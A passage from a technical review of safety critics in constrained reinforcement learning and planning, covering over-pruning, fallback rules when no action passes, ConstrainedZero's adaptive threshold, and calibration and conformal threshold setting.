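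Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove a bound on the new policy's probability of failure after each update:

$$V_{\text{new}}\;\le\;\chi+\zeta-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

In the bound, χ is the limit on failure probability, and ζ accounts for the error in estimating the old policy's failure rate from a finite sample. Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates danger, so a more cautious critic lowers the bound. The last term accounts for the change in policy. In that term, δ limits the size of each update, and ε is the largest change in danger, over all states, from following the new policy instead of the old one for a single step.

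The bound holds with high probability, but it is too loose to give a useful number at the paper's settings. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is 1,400ε. Canceling it requires an overestimate Δ of at least 14ε. The proof's worst case, ε = 2, would require an overestimate of 28, but the critic's outputs cannot exceed 1. If ε were only 0.01, an overestimate of 0.14 would be enough. The formula is more useful for showing that caution can offset the risk of a changing policy than for certifying a particular robot.

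The paper also describes how too much caution can stall the program. If α is very large, no action passes the critic's test, so the program keeps drawing new actions forever. The code therefore draws at most 100 times and, if none passes, takes the action with the lowest predicted danger. This fallback breaks the guarantee early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate.

The threshold is very strict. It equals (1 − γ) times the limit χ minus the previous round's failure rate, or (1 − γ)(χ − failure rate). With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and no recent failures, it is 0.0003. If 5% of recent runs failed, it is negative, and an action passes only if the critic predicts a negative probability.

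Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC in five simulated tasks. In two, a point or a car had to avoid traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it or without leaving a marked area. In the fifth, a four-legged robot that could already stand had to learn to walk. CSC cut the failure rate during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better reward. One method in the comparison, which used an ensemble of 20 networks as its safety critic, also eventually reached almost no failures, but CSC did so much earlier.

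The caution mostly slowed learning. With a stricter limit, the robots failed less often, but their reward rose more slowly. Even with a limit of zero, they failed quite a few times because the critic was inaccurate at first. Each result comes from only four runs. The critic kept learning, so new data could correct some of its excess caution. A planner with a fixed critic can't make that correction.

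Later methods apply caution more selectively. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the predicted costs of unsafe and unfamiliar actions until the average predicted cost of those actions reaches a set level. Gao and colleagues keep a memory of recent unsafe states and add a cost to states that resemble them. They reduce this added cost when the critic starts to overestimate. *Don't Trade Off Safety* adds a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation to the average prediction, and acknowledges that this narrows the set of policies the agent may use.

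*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest of four critics' cost estimates. Even if each critic is unbiased, this estimate exceeds the true cost on average, by about one standard deviation if their errors are independent and normally distributed. Larger errors therefore lead to more caution. This fits the paper's results for a simulated running robot, which had the largest prediction errors and behaved more cautiously than the other test systems.

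### False alarms that training does not correct

Overestimates can also build up unintentionally. Parthasarathy and colleagues sketch a proof that C-MCTS's training cycle eventually produces a planner that stays within its budget. The proof concerns cost-critical states, where the choice of action determines whether the expected cost exceeds the budget.

1. A learned critic is almost never exactly right, so it either overestimates or underestimates the cost of each action in these states.
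2. If it overestimates the cost, the planner prunes the branch. The result is safe but, in their words, "potentially conservative".
3. If it underestimates the cost, the planner can follow the branch in the training simulator and cause a violation.
4. The violation becomes part of the next dataset, and the retrained critic no longer underestimates that cost.
5. As the cycle repeats, every underestimate that the planner encounters turns into an overestimate, until there are no more violations.

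This is an argument for safety in the limit. It doesn't give the number of rounds needed, and it covers only the actions the planner tries in the training simulator. It also assumes that correcting one underestimate doesn't create another. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so retraining on one violation can change its predictions for other states.

The argument does not show that the remaining plans are good. A critic that assigned an enormous cost to every action would satisfy the conclusion immediately, because the planner would prune every branch, safe or unsafe. In the argument's final step, the critic overestimates the cost of every cost-critical action the planner has visited. Small overestimates do no harm, since the planner prunes an action only if its estimated cost takes the total over the budget. But if an overestimate does take the total over the budget,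 nothing in the cycle lowers it again.

Suppose ten actions each have a true cost of 0.9 and the budget is 1. The critic overestimates five of them by 0.2 and underestimates the other five by 0.2, so its average estimate is correct. The planner prunes the first five, estimated at 1.1, and keeps the others, estimated at 0.7. New data then raise the estimates for the kept actions to 0.9, but the estimates for the pruned actions stay at 1.1 because the planner no longer tries them. Pruning has left a critic that was unbiased on average with an average estimate of 1.0, which is too high, and has removed half of the safe actions.

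The effect is weaker in practice than in this example because C-MCTS keeps actions on which its ensemble disagrees, and data from similar states can lower the estimate for a pruned action. In the Rocksample experiments, the planner also operated close to its budget and earned high rewards, so it cannot have lost many valuable plans. It could more easily lose a single good route through an unusual region.

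A planner can also look for its own false alarms if it is rewarded for exploring. SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), combines pessimism about safety with a bonus for exploration. On a real race car, it improved on a policy trained from fixed data and stayed within the safety constraint throughout. The paper also describes a variant that learns directly from costs, which keeps the safety guarantee but is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

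### Testing single paths against an average budget

A planner can discard good plans even with a perfect critic. In C-MCTS, the budget limits the *expected* cost, but the pruning rule adds up the cost along a single path. Suppose a rover crosses rough ground, which costs 0.4 half the time and 1.3 the other half, and finishing the trip costs another 0.1. The total is either 0.5 or 1.4, with an average of 0.95, so the plan fits within a budget of 1 even though one path exceeds it.

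At the root, a perfect critic predicts 0.95 and the planner keeps the action. Further down, the tree has a separate node for each outcome. The path to the unlucky outcome already has a cost of 1.3, so every continuation fails the test and the planner adds no branches there. The planner then estimates what the rover could still earn after bad luck using only quick simulated moves, with no search to improve the estimate. This can make the whole plan look worse than it is, and the planner may choose another.

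The same test can also be too lenient. After a lucky crossing, the path cost is only 0.4, so the rule allows the rover to add another 0.6. If it does, the lucky trips total 1.0 and the unlucky ones at least 1.3, for an average of at least 1.15, which is above the limit of 1.0. A test based on the average would combine both outcomes, so if the lucky trips totaled 0.5, the unlucky ones could reach 1.5.

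Kurečka and colleagues found an error in how both RAMCP and CC-POMCP track the budget, so either planner can exceed it even when the part of the tree it has explored contains a safe policy.

Some designers may prefer the strict test. If the rover's battery holds only one unit of energy, a trip that needs 1.4 units fails, even if trips on other days use less. In that case the budget applies to each trip, so the designer should state it that way and train the critic to predict the probability of exceeding it.

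### How false alarms add up

A plan survives only if the critic accepts every step. If the critic wrongly rejects 5% of safe actions, and its errors at different steps are independent, a safe 20-step plan survives with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A safe 50-step plan survives 8% of the time. For a safe 20-step plan to survive 95% of the time, the critic could wrongly reject only about one safe action in 390.

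A single safe plan is most likely to be pruned when the critic's errors are independent. A neural network gives neighbouring states similar scores, so if it accepts one step, it will probably accept the next. If it always accepted or rejected all the steps together, it would keep the plan 95% of the time. In this example, the rate for real critics is between 36% and 95%.

Having several routes also helps. If five routes are equally good and the critic's errors are independent, at least one route survives pruning 89% of the time. But similar routes often share features, such as loose gravel or a nearby wall, so one systematic error can remove them all.

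Searching only a few steps ahead does not avoid the problem, because the planner searches again after each real step and the critic must accept an action each time. A 20-step trip therefore needs at least 20 acceptances, even if the tree is only five steps deep.

The repeated checks in a long plan give a critic more chances to reject a safe route, but also more chances to catch a real danger. If an accident becomes likely three steps in advance and the critic has a 30% chance of missing the danger at each step, it has only a 2.7% chance of missing it all three times, again assuming independent errors.

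### The signs of over-pruning

Over-pruning often looks like safe behaviour because the agent has few accidents, but it avoids them by taking long detours, repeating harmless moves or stopping. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some rival methods kept their costs low by staying in "safe but unproductive regions" instead of completing the task.

In SQRL's cube-rotation task from 2020, for example, the robot hand dropped the cube less often with the critic but also rotated it less well. The extra eighth of a turn in the new task probably required movements unlike those in the critic's training data. Srinivasan and colleagues also report that when no action passed the critic's check, the program took the one with the lowest predicted risk. This usually steadied the robot but limited the reward it could get for the rest of the run.

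In a tree search, over-pruning also leaves few surviving actions at each node. A rover on a narrow ridge should have few options, so a low count alone does not prove over-pruning. It is more suspicious on open ground, or when an agent stops even though its average cost is far below its budget.

Counting violations alone can hide these problems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) compared several methods for driving a simulated vehicle through a city with restricted areas. Some had few violations but never learned to complete the task. The paper's own method completed it, with almost no violations when the critic was trained in advance. When the critic learned during the task instead, the method still had 87% and 83% fewer violations than the two other methods that consistently reached the goal.

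This critic evaluates *options*, courses of action that last several steps, such as driving from one junction to another. This may limit false alarms. If a safe 20-step plan consists of four options and the critic wrongly rejects 5% of safe options, it keeps the plan 81% of the time, compared with 36% if it checked each step separately with the same error rate. The advantage would disappear if longer options were much harder to evaluate.

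### When false alarms are worth accepting

The receding-horizon critic shows what a designer gains and loses by choosing caution. It combines five networks and, with the paper's settings, averages the two most pessimistic predictions. The paper compares its fall predictions with those of SafeFall, an earlier method for humanoid robots, on a simulated four-legged robot that received random pushes.

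| Measure | Flat ground, receding-horizon critic | Flat ground, SafeFall | Uneven ground, receding-horizon critic | Uneven ground, SafeFall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| False alarms | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Average warning before a fall | 30 steps | 12 steps | 25 steps | 17 steps |

The receding-horizon critic had fewer misses and gave earlier warnings, but it had more than four times as many false alarms. The paper treats safety as the positive result, so it calls a miss a "false positive" and a false alarm a "false negative". Many other papers treat danger as the positive result, which reverses the terms.

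These error rates are hard to reconcile with the paper's reported accuracy, which is between 55% and 62% for both methods. A critic that misses 8% of unsafe runs and wrongly rejects 7.4% of safe ones should be right more than 92% of the time. The two sets of figures may come from different calculations, so the direction of the difference between the methods is more reliable than its size.

The paper defends the extra false alarms on the grounds that misses are worse in high-risk settings. How much worse a miss must be to justify them depends on how common unsafe runs are. On flat ground, the cautious critic avoids 8.8 misses per 100 unsafe runs and adds 5.8 false alarms per 100 safe ones. If half of all runs are unsafe, this trade-off is worthwhile even if a miss does slightly less harm than a false alarm. If only one run in 100 is unsafe, a miss has to do about 65 times as much harm as a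 false alarm.

A factor of 65 is easy to justify when a fall would destroy an expensive robot or injure someone, since a false alarm may only delay the robot by a few seconds before it can try again. In a related argument, Gao and colleagues favor overestimating cost in regions where violations are likely, because this discourages the agent from exploring them. They add that these overestimates spread only a little during training, since the policy tends to avoid the actions concerned.

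This argument assumes that rejecting an action leaves the agent somewhere safe. A rover on flat ground can usually stop and wait, but stopping is itself risky for a car in a fast lane or a walking robot in the middle of a stride. If false alarms remove every good way to continue, the agent may have to take a worse one.

The horizon experiment offers some evidence that too much caution can make a robot less reliable at the task the critic is meant to protect. When the critic looked 50 steps ahead, the extra interventions reduced the robot's reward and could also lower its success rate.

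Strong overestimates also make an emergency harder to handle. When no action passes, both SQRL and CSC take the one with the lowest predicted danger, which works only if the critic ranks the actions correctly. If it scores every action close to 1, small errors determine which action the agent takes.

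## Keeping the search going when no action passes

A strict threshold can reject every action an agent has. Suppose the wind rises while the rover is halfway along its ridge. Going on carries a 6% chance of tipping over, turning back 4%, and standing still 8%. With a threshold of 1%, the critic correctly rejects all three. Deep in a search tree this does little harm, because the planner can treat the state as a dead end and look for a route around it. At the root, the rover has to take one of the rejected actions, because even standing still is one of them.

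Safety proofs often assume that this problem does not arise. Srinivasan and colleagues, for example, assume that every safe state has a safe action, but their formal condition requires only an action with a nonzero chance of reaching another safe state. All three of the rover's moves meet that condition even though none passes the threshold.

### Fallback rules

The simplest rule, which SQRL and Conservative Safety Critics use, is to take the least dangerous action, so the rover turns back. Threshold UCT, the planner of Kurečka and colleagues, does something similar. When no plan fits the budget, it stops mixing actions and takes the one with the lowest expected future cost. The rule needs no extra training, but it ignores reward. If going on had a risk of 4.1%, the rover would still turn back to reduce the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. SQRL and Conservative Safety Critics also compare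 only the actions they have drawn from the policy. Bharadhwaj and colleagues set a limit of 100 draws, so if the policy proposes the safest action 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that it is never drawn.

The agent can instead hand control to a separate recovery policy, as in Recovery RL. This policy can learn a whole sequence of moves, such as backing off a ridge. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that this protects the agent if the critic is correct and the recovery policy lowers the predicted danger. The designer must also decide when the task policy gets control back. With a single threshold of 0.10, a robot whose predicted risk hovers around that value keeps switching between the two policies. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) allows two thresholds. For example, its safety policy could take over at 0.10 and give up control only when the predicted risk of the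 task policy's action falls below 0.05.

The remaining option is to raise the threshold until an action passes. At 0.05 the rover can turn back, and at 0.07 it can also go on, which it will probably do if the rock is close. The planner can still choose the most rewarding action that passes, but it needs a rule for how far the threshold may rise. ConstrainedZero, the 2024 planner for problems with a hidden state, adjusts the threshold during the search.

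### How ConstrainedZero plans

Moss and colleagues built ConstrainedZero on BetaZero, their 2023 planner, which extended the methods of the game-playing program AlphaZero to problems with hidden states. ConstrainedZero and BetaZero both plan over *beliefs*, which are probability distributions over the states the agent might be in. The program can represent a belief as, say, 500 guessed states. If an action would cause a failure in 10 of them, its immediate probability of failure is 0.02. The program updates the belief after each action and observation. The planner treats the belief as the state, so it can use ordinary tree search, with one node for each belief.

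Belief updates are slow, so the planner cannot afford to simulate every branch to the end. A neural network estimates what lies beyond the tree. Its input is a summary of the belief, such as the mean and standard deviation of the agent's possible positions, and one of its three outputs, or *heads*, is the probability of failure. To train this head, Moss and colleagues run many episodes with the planner and label each recorded belief 1 if the run failed at that step or later, and 0 otherwise. With $e$ for the label and $\hat p$ for the prediction, the training loss is

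$$-e\ln \hat p-(1-e)\ln(1-\hat p).$$

If 3 of 100 similar records have the label 1, the loss is lowest at $\hat p$ = 0.03, so the output is an estimate of the probability of failure. The planner then searches with the new network, and the cycle repeats with training data from the new runs.

During the search, the planner combines the network's estimate $p'$ with the chance $p$ of failing immediately, using the earlier formula, $p+\delta(1-p)p'$. The weight δ has the same effect as giving each run a 1 − δ chance of ending safely after the current step. Moss and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that immediate and later failures are independent, which can overstate the danger. For example, if the same tenth of the possible hidden states leads to failure at either step, the true probability is 10%, but the formula gives 19% with δ = 1.

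The running average of these results is the failure estimate $F(b,a)$ for action $a$ at belief $b$. The planner selects the action with the highest value of

$$\bar Q(b,a)+c\,P(b,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(b)}}{1+N(b,a)}\qquad\text{among those with}\quad F(b,a)\le\Delta'(b).$$

Here $\bar Q$ is the average reward rescaled to $[0,1]$, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ controls exploration. The factor $P(b,a)$ comes from the network's policy head and steers exploration toward actions that earlier searches favoured. The planner applies the same limit $\Delta'(b)$ when it makes its final choice at the root.

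### A threshold that moves during the search

The limit starts at the target failure probability, $\Delta_0$. Moss and colleagues adjust it with a version of *adaptive conformal inference*, a statistical method. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced the method for forecasts that give a range instead of a single number, such as forecasts of tomorrow's stock-market volatility. The method widens the next range if the true value falls outside the current one, and narrows it slightly if the value falls inside.

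In ConstrainedZero, each belief has its own threshold $\Delta(b)$. Whenever the planner updates a failure estimate, it sets err to 1 if the estimate is above the threshold and to 0 if it is not, and then applies

$$\Delta(b)\leftarrow\Delta(b)+\eta\,(\mathrm{err}-\Delta_0).$$

With a target of 0.01 and a step size η of 0.1, each estimate above the threshold raises the threshold by 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099. Each estimate within the threshold lowers it by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so it takes 99 of these to offset one increase.

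The planner clips $\Delta(b)$ to the range between the lowest and highest failure estimates at that node, so at least one action always passes. It also sets the limit $\Delta'(b)$ to the larger of $\Delta(b)$ and the target $\Delta_0$, so the test is never stricter than the target.

For the rover on the windy ridge, the estimates are 0.04 for turning back, 0.06 for going on and 0.08 for standing still. If an exceedance occurs when the threshold is 0.01, the update would raise the threshold to 0.109, but clipping limits it to 0.08, so all three actions pass. If the estimates then stay the same and every observation is compliant, standing still stops passing after the first observation and going on after the 21st. The threshold reaches 0.04 after the 40th and stays there, where only turning back passes.

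The experiments used a far smaller step, 0.00001, which Moss and colleagues chose for stability after larger steps led to riskier behaviour and higher rewards. With that step, raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.04 would take about 3,000 exceedances, whereas clipping raises it at once if 0.04 is the lowest estimate at the node. Clipping must therefore have caused nearly all the loosening in the reported results, which makes the method similar to taking the least dangerous action when none passes. The methods differ when the lowest estimate later drops. Because the threshold falls by only 0.0000001 per compliant observation, the threshold can stay high and let other actions through, at least until the planner adds a new action to the node and resets the threshold to the target.

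Moss and colleagues also write that Gibbs and Candès proved that the threshold converges to the target. The actual theorem concerns how often errors occur. For a target rate α, a starting level $\alpha_1$ and $T$ observations, it states that

$$\Big|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\Big|\le\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\eta}{T\eta}.$$

The proof works because errors and correct forecasts move the level in opposite directions by fixed amounts, and the level cannot go far outside the range from 0 to 1. The moves must therefore balance in the long run, which determines the share of errors.

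In ConstrainedZero, an error is an estimate above the threshold, so at best the theorem implies that 1% of the estimates exceed the threshold. This does not limit how often the agent fails. If every action at a node had a failure probability of 0.5, the threshold would climb to about 0.5 and exceedances would become rare, but the agent would still fail half the time. With the step size from the experiments, the bound is also above 1, and so gives no information, until a single node has had about 99,000 updates. Clipping is a further problem because it changes the update rule. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) explains that a designer can change how the ranges are built without losing the guarantee, provided that the update rule stays the same.

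### Results on three tasks

Moss and colleagues tested the planner on three simulated tasks. In LightDark, an agent moves along a line and has to stop within one unit of the origin. Stopping anywhere else is a failure. Its position readings are accurate only near a light ten units away, so the safer plan is to visit the light first. In the aircraft task, the agent changes its vertical speed to stay more than 50 metres above or below an approaching aircraft when they pass. It loses reward for raising an alert or reversing a manoeuvre. In the carbon-storage task, it injects CO₂ into porous rock and can drill, take measurements, change the injection rate or stop. Any leak is a failure.

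The target failure probability was 0.01 for the first two tasks and 0.05 for carbon storage. The table shows failure rates and average returns (total discounted reward) over 100 runs for the full planner and versions with parts removed.

| Version | LightDark: failures | LightDark: return | Aircraft: failures | Aircraft: return | Carbon storage: failures | Carbon storage: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
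| ConstrainedZero | 0.01 | 13.07 | 0.00 | −0.74 | 0.05 | 2.62 |
| Fixed threshold | 0.66 | 27.47 | 0.03 | −1.00 | 0.69 | 6.18 |
| Search without the network | 0.01 | 1.86 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 6.87 |
| Policy head only | 0.01 | 12.88 | 0.00 | −0.86 | 0.06 | 2.45 |
| Reward head only | 0.72 | 28.00 | 0.16 | −0.20 | 0.38 | 4.27 |
| Failure head only | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −1.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The full planner's failure rates matched the targets, although the standard error of 0.02 for carbon storage means the true rate could be somewhat above 0.05. Choosing actions by predicted failure alone led to no leaks in carbon storage, but also no return. In LightDark, the same rule failed in 80% of runs, so the failure estimates were not reliable enough to act on by themselves.

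Without search, the policy head did almost as well as the full planner. Most of the benefit at decision time therefore came from what the network had learned, though it had learned this by imitating the adaptive search.

Moss and colleagues also compared ConstrainedZero with BetaZero, which had the same network and search settings but subtracted a penalty for failures from the reward. On LightDark, they varied the penalty from 10 to 1,000, and ConstrainedZero achieved a better combination of safety and return across that range. On the aircraft task, ConstrainedZero met the safety target earlier in training.

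### Why the fixed threshold was less safe

A planner with a fixed limit of 0.01 failed in 66% of runs, while one that could relax the limit failed in 1%. Moss and colleagues explain that a planner with a fixed constraint does not account for the outcomes of its actions, whereas an adaptive one responds to feedback from the environment. They add that a fixed limit may be too conservative or too risky.

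Their selection formula suggests a more specific cause. The code multiplies each action's score by 1 if the action passes the limit and by 0 otherwise. When no action passes, every score is 0 and the actions tie, so a limit that is too strict can remove all protection when the agent needs it. If two actions have failure estimates of 0.02 and 0.90, for example, a fixed limit of 0.01 gives both a score of 0, and the code may pick either, depending on how it breaks ties. With clipping, the limit rises to 0.02 and only the safer action passes.

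Training can then reinforce the mistake, because the policy head learns to imitate the choices the search made. The LightDark results fit this account, since the fixed version's failure rate and return were close to those of the reward head alone, as if it had no constraint. Moss and colleagues do not report how often no action passed, so the size of the effect is unknown. They also did not test a fixed threshold that falls back on the least dangerous action, so the experiment shows that a planner needs a sensible fallback, but not that it has to be an adaptive threshold.

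### The case against relaxing the limit

One objection to the update is that it raises the limit when the estimated risks are high, which is when a safety engineer would want more caution. If all the actions are dangerous, raising the limit adds no risk, because the agent has to take one of them. The objection is stronger when a safer action is available. With the larger step size, the rover's limit rose to 0.08, so the rover could go on at a risk of 6% although turning back carried only 4%. Clipping the limit to the lowest estimate would have been enough to keep the search going.

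Moss and colleagues concede that adapting the threshold while planning with approximate estimates "may lead to deviations" from the target. They reply that a fixed threshold does not guarantee safety either, and that in their experiments adapting it helped the planner find policies that matched the target. They also acknowledge that the method may need more computing power than existing planners. Their results support the reply, but all the feedback that moves the threshold comes from simulated futures and the network's own estimates, so the threshold cannot correct for a danger the network misses.

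Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, make a similar criticism of a planner that is evidently ConstrainedZero. They argue that because its network is trained offline, nobody knows how much error the difference between simulated and real data introduces. Their own planner uses no such network and keeps only safe actions in the tree, so the user can stop the search at any time and still get an action that is safe according to the tree built so far.

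Zhitnikov and Indelman's planner also corrects a side effect of rejecting actions late. Suppose a node has had ten visits, six through a dangerous action worth 100 and four through a safe one worth 50, so its average is 80. If the planner rejects the dangerous action but keeps that average, it overestimates what the agent can safely achieve from the node. The planner therefore removes the rejected visits from the average, which lowers it to 50. In simulated tests, the planner chose safer and more rewarding actions than a baseline that penalized violations, even with very few simulations.

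Kurečka and colleagues point out that ConstrainedZero also does not track the risk the agent has already taken earlier in the trip. After surviving a 1% risk, the agent can accept another 1% at its next decision, just as the rover could attempt a second ridge.

### Safety filters that tighten after errors

Adaptive conformal inference can also move a threshold in the cautious direction. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies it to an action filter that switches between a task policy and a learned safe policy. The method, ACoFi, can be strict because the safe policy always supplies an action when the filter rejects one.

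The filter uses a learned value function from reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that works out from which states a system can still avoid failure. Its scale runs the opposite way from a safety critic's, since high values are safe and negative ones unsafe. An ordinary filter allows the task policy's action if its value $Q$ is at least a small fixed margin ε. ACoFi also checks how far such predictions have been wrong:

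1. After each step, it recalculates the value of the last action from the state that followed and records by how much the prediction was too optimistic, if at all.
2. It finds a level $q$ that a share $1-\alpha_t$ of the past errors did not exceed.
3. It allows the next task action only if $Q\ge q+\gamma\varepsilon+(1-\gamma)\,l$, where $l$ is the current safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.
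4. If the latest error was larger than the $q$ in force at the time, it lowers $\alpha_t$, which makes $q$ larger and the filter stricter. If not, it raises $\alpha_t$ slightly.

With γ = 0.98, ε = 0.1, $q$ = 0.3 and $l$ = 2, the action needs a value of at least 0.438 to pass, so an action with a value of 0.4 would pass the fixed filter but not this one. In the first experiment, the target error rate α was 0.2 and the step size 0.05, so a large error lowered $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and a good prediction raised it by 0.01.

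Huriot and colleagues prove that, in the long run, at most a fraction α of all steps use a task action that leads to a value below ε. They call this a soft guarantee. With α = 0.2, it permits such an action at up to one step in five, and it does not directly limit collisions because the value is learned. The guarantee takes effect fairly quickly, since after 600 steps with these settings the share of large errors must be within about 0.03 of the target.

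The first test used a simulated car that had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles. Over 16 runs of about 600 steps each, the fixed filter averaged 1.2 unsafe steps per run and ACoFi averaged none. When random disturbances affected both speed and steering, the fixed filter averaged 3.4 and ACoFi 2.4. The car reached the goal all five times in every run, but ACoFi used the safe policy more often. Without disturbances, ACoFi used it for 22 steps per run, compared with 10 for the fixed filter.

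The second test was harder, with more complex motion and randomly placed obstacles. Each result is an average over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Controller | Unsafe steps | Steps under the safe policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 287.2 | none | 5.92 |
| Fixed filter | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
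| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

At α = 0.2, ACoFi had about a quarter as many unsafe steps as the fixed filter, although it used the safe policy slightly less. The improvement therefore came from better timing rather than more frequent switching. With either filter, the car reached only about a fifth as many goals as it did without one. Unsafe steps were counted using the learned value function, so any danger the function fails to detect is also missing from these counts.

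## Calibrating the threshold and testing the result

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts a threshold as errors occur, but most safety critics use a threshold that the designer fixes in advance. The designer therefore has to know what a given threshold allows and check that the planner behaves accordingly.

### What a threshold permits

In the 2020 lava-pit task of Srinivasan and colleagues, the agent walked round the pits at a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge between them at 0.2. It did so consistently over several trials, even though random noise in its movements made crossing the bridge risky.

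The 0.2 threshold limits a discounted score, although the paper describes it as a maximum failure probability. The critic's discount factor was 0.65 in this task, so an action that leads to a fall $k$ steps later with probability $p$ scores $p\times 0.65^k$. The table shows the highest probability of a fall that each threshold allows.

| Steps until the fall | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
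| 1 | 8% | 31% |
| 3 | 18% | 73% |
| 5 | 43% | 100% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% |

At 0.2, the filter accepts a 73% chance of falling in three steps. It may still reject a later action as the fall gets closer, if the agent then has a way to avoid it. The experiment therefore shows that the threshold changes how much risk the agent takes, but not that a threshold of 0.2 keeps the failure rate below 20%. The paper gives no failure rates for the two settings.

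Srinivasan's team chose thresholds and discount factors during pre-training because trying out values on the target task would have been unsafe. A threshold chosen this way suits the easier pre-training task and may be too strict or too loose for the harder target task.

### From scores to probabilities

Even without the discount, a critic's output is not necessarily a probability. The last layer of a classification network converts any number into one between 0 and 1, but this doesn't ensure that events with an output of 0.05 happen 5% of the time. Networks are often overconfident, and the mix of training examples also shifts their outputs. For example, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, trained safety predictors on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, which inflates the predicted danger if unsafe cases are rarer in practice.

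A predictor is *calibrated* if the events it gives a probability of 5% happen about 5% of the time, and likewise for every other value. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*. The tester sorts the predictions into groups of similar value and compares the average prediction $\bar p_j$ in each group with the observed frequency $f_j$:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\,\big|f_j-\bar p_j\big| .$$

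Here $n_j$ is the number of predictions in group $j$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose a critic predicts an average risk of 2% for 900 actions, and 3% of them end badly. For another 100 actions it predicts an average risk of 60%, and 30% end badly. The calibration error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.039. This looks small even though the predicted risk in the second group is twice the observed rate, so a designer should also check the error in the groups near the threshold.

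Mao and colleagues measured calibration on vehicles that steer from camera images, including a simulated racing car that had to stay on the track and a donkey car, a small physical car that had to stay in its lane. The predictors estimated the probability that the vehicle would be safe a set number of frames later. For the simplest network, calibration cut the error on the racing car from 0.0715 to 0.0079 at 60 frames. On the donkey car, it cut the error from 0.2798 to 0.0745 at 90 frames.

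*Isotonic regression* worked best for the racing car. It replaces each score with the accident frequency observed among similar scores in held-out data, and merges neighbouring groups wherever the frequency would fall as the score rises. Suppose three equal-sized groups with raw scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 had accidents 4%, 3% and 20% of the time. Isotonic regression gives the first two groups a risk of 3.5% and the third 20%. At a threshold of 0.05, the planner would keep the first two groups, which it would have pruned on their raw scores.

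The results for a third system, a simulated cart that balances a pole, are harder to accept. For one network, the paper reports a calibration error of 0.74 and a *Brier score*, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, of 0.19. The Brier score cannot be lower than the square of the calibration error, which is 0.55 here.

Even after calibration, these predictors are too imprecise for a strict threshold. The remaining error of 0.0745 on the donkey car is larger than a threshold of 0.05. Mao and colleagues also computed a 95% margin of error for the average prediction in each group, which averaged 0.06 for the donkey car and 0.09 for the racing car. With that margin, a group of racing-car predictions averaging 5% risk could have a true risk anywhere from 0 to 14%.

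Calibration also does not make a critic better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, so it changes the probability a threshold corresponds to without changing which actions look riskier. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, trained a collision predictor with and without a calibration term in its loss function. Without the term, the calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.14, but the probability that a random collision scored higher than a random safe case fell only from 0.88 to 0.87.

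A predictor can also be well calibrated but useless for telling safe actions from unsafe ones. About 12% of their examples were collisions, so a predictor that gave every action a risk of 12% would have a calibration error of zero. Its Brier score would be 0.106, against 0.08 for their trained model. Planners such as C-MCTS depend on calibration because they compare predicted cost with a budget. A filter that only has to separate high scores from low ones doesn't need calibration if the designer sets the threshold from data.

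### Setting the threshold from known hazards

*Conformal calibration* sets a threshold that limits how often the critic misses hazards, whatever its scores mean. The procedure is short and uses a set of recorded hazards, say 99, that were not used to train the critic.

1. Score all 99 hazards with the critic.
2. Sort the scores and take the fifth lowest as the threshold.
3. Reject every new action that scores at or above it.

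The critic will then miss a new hazard from the same source as the 99 at most 5% of the time. When the new hazard is ranked with the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. The critic misses it only if its score is among the five lowest, which has a probability of 5/100. In general, with $n$ hazards and a permitted miss rate δ, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest score, where $k$ is δ($n$ + 1) rounded down.

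The argument assumes that the 100 hazards are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, but it assumes nothing about the network. A poor critic gets the same guarantee as a good one, but it needs a lower threshold and so rejects more safe actions.

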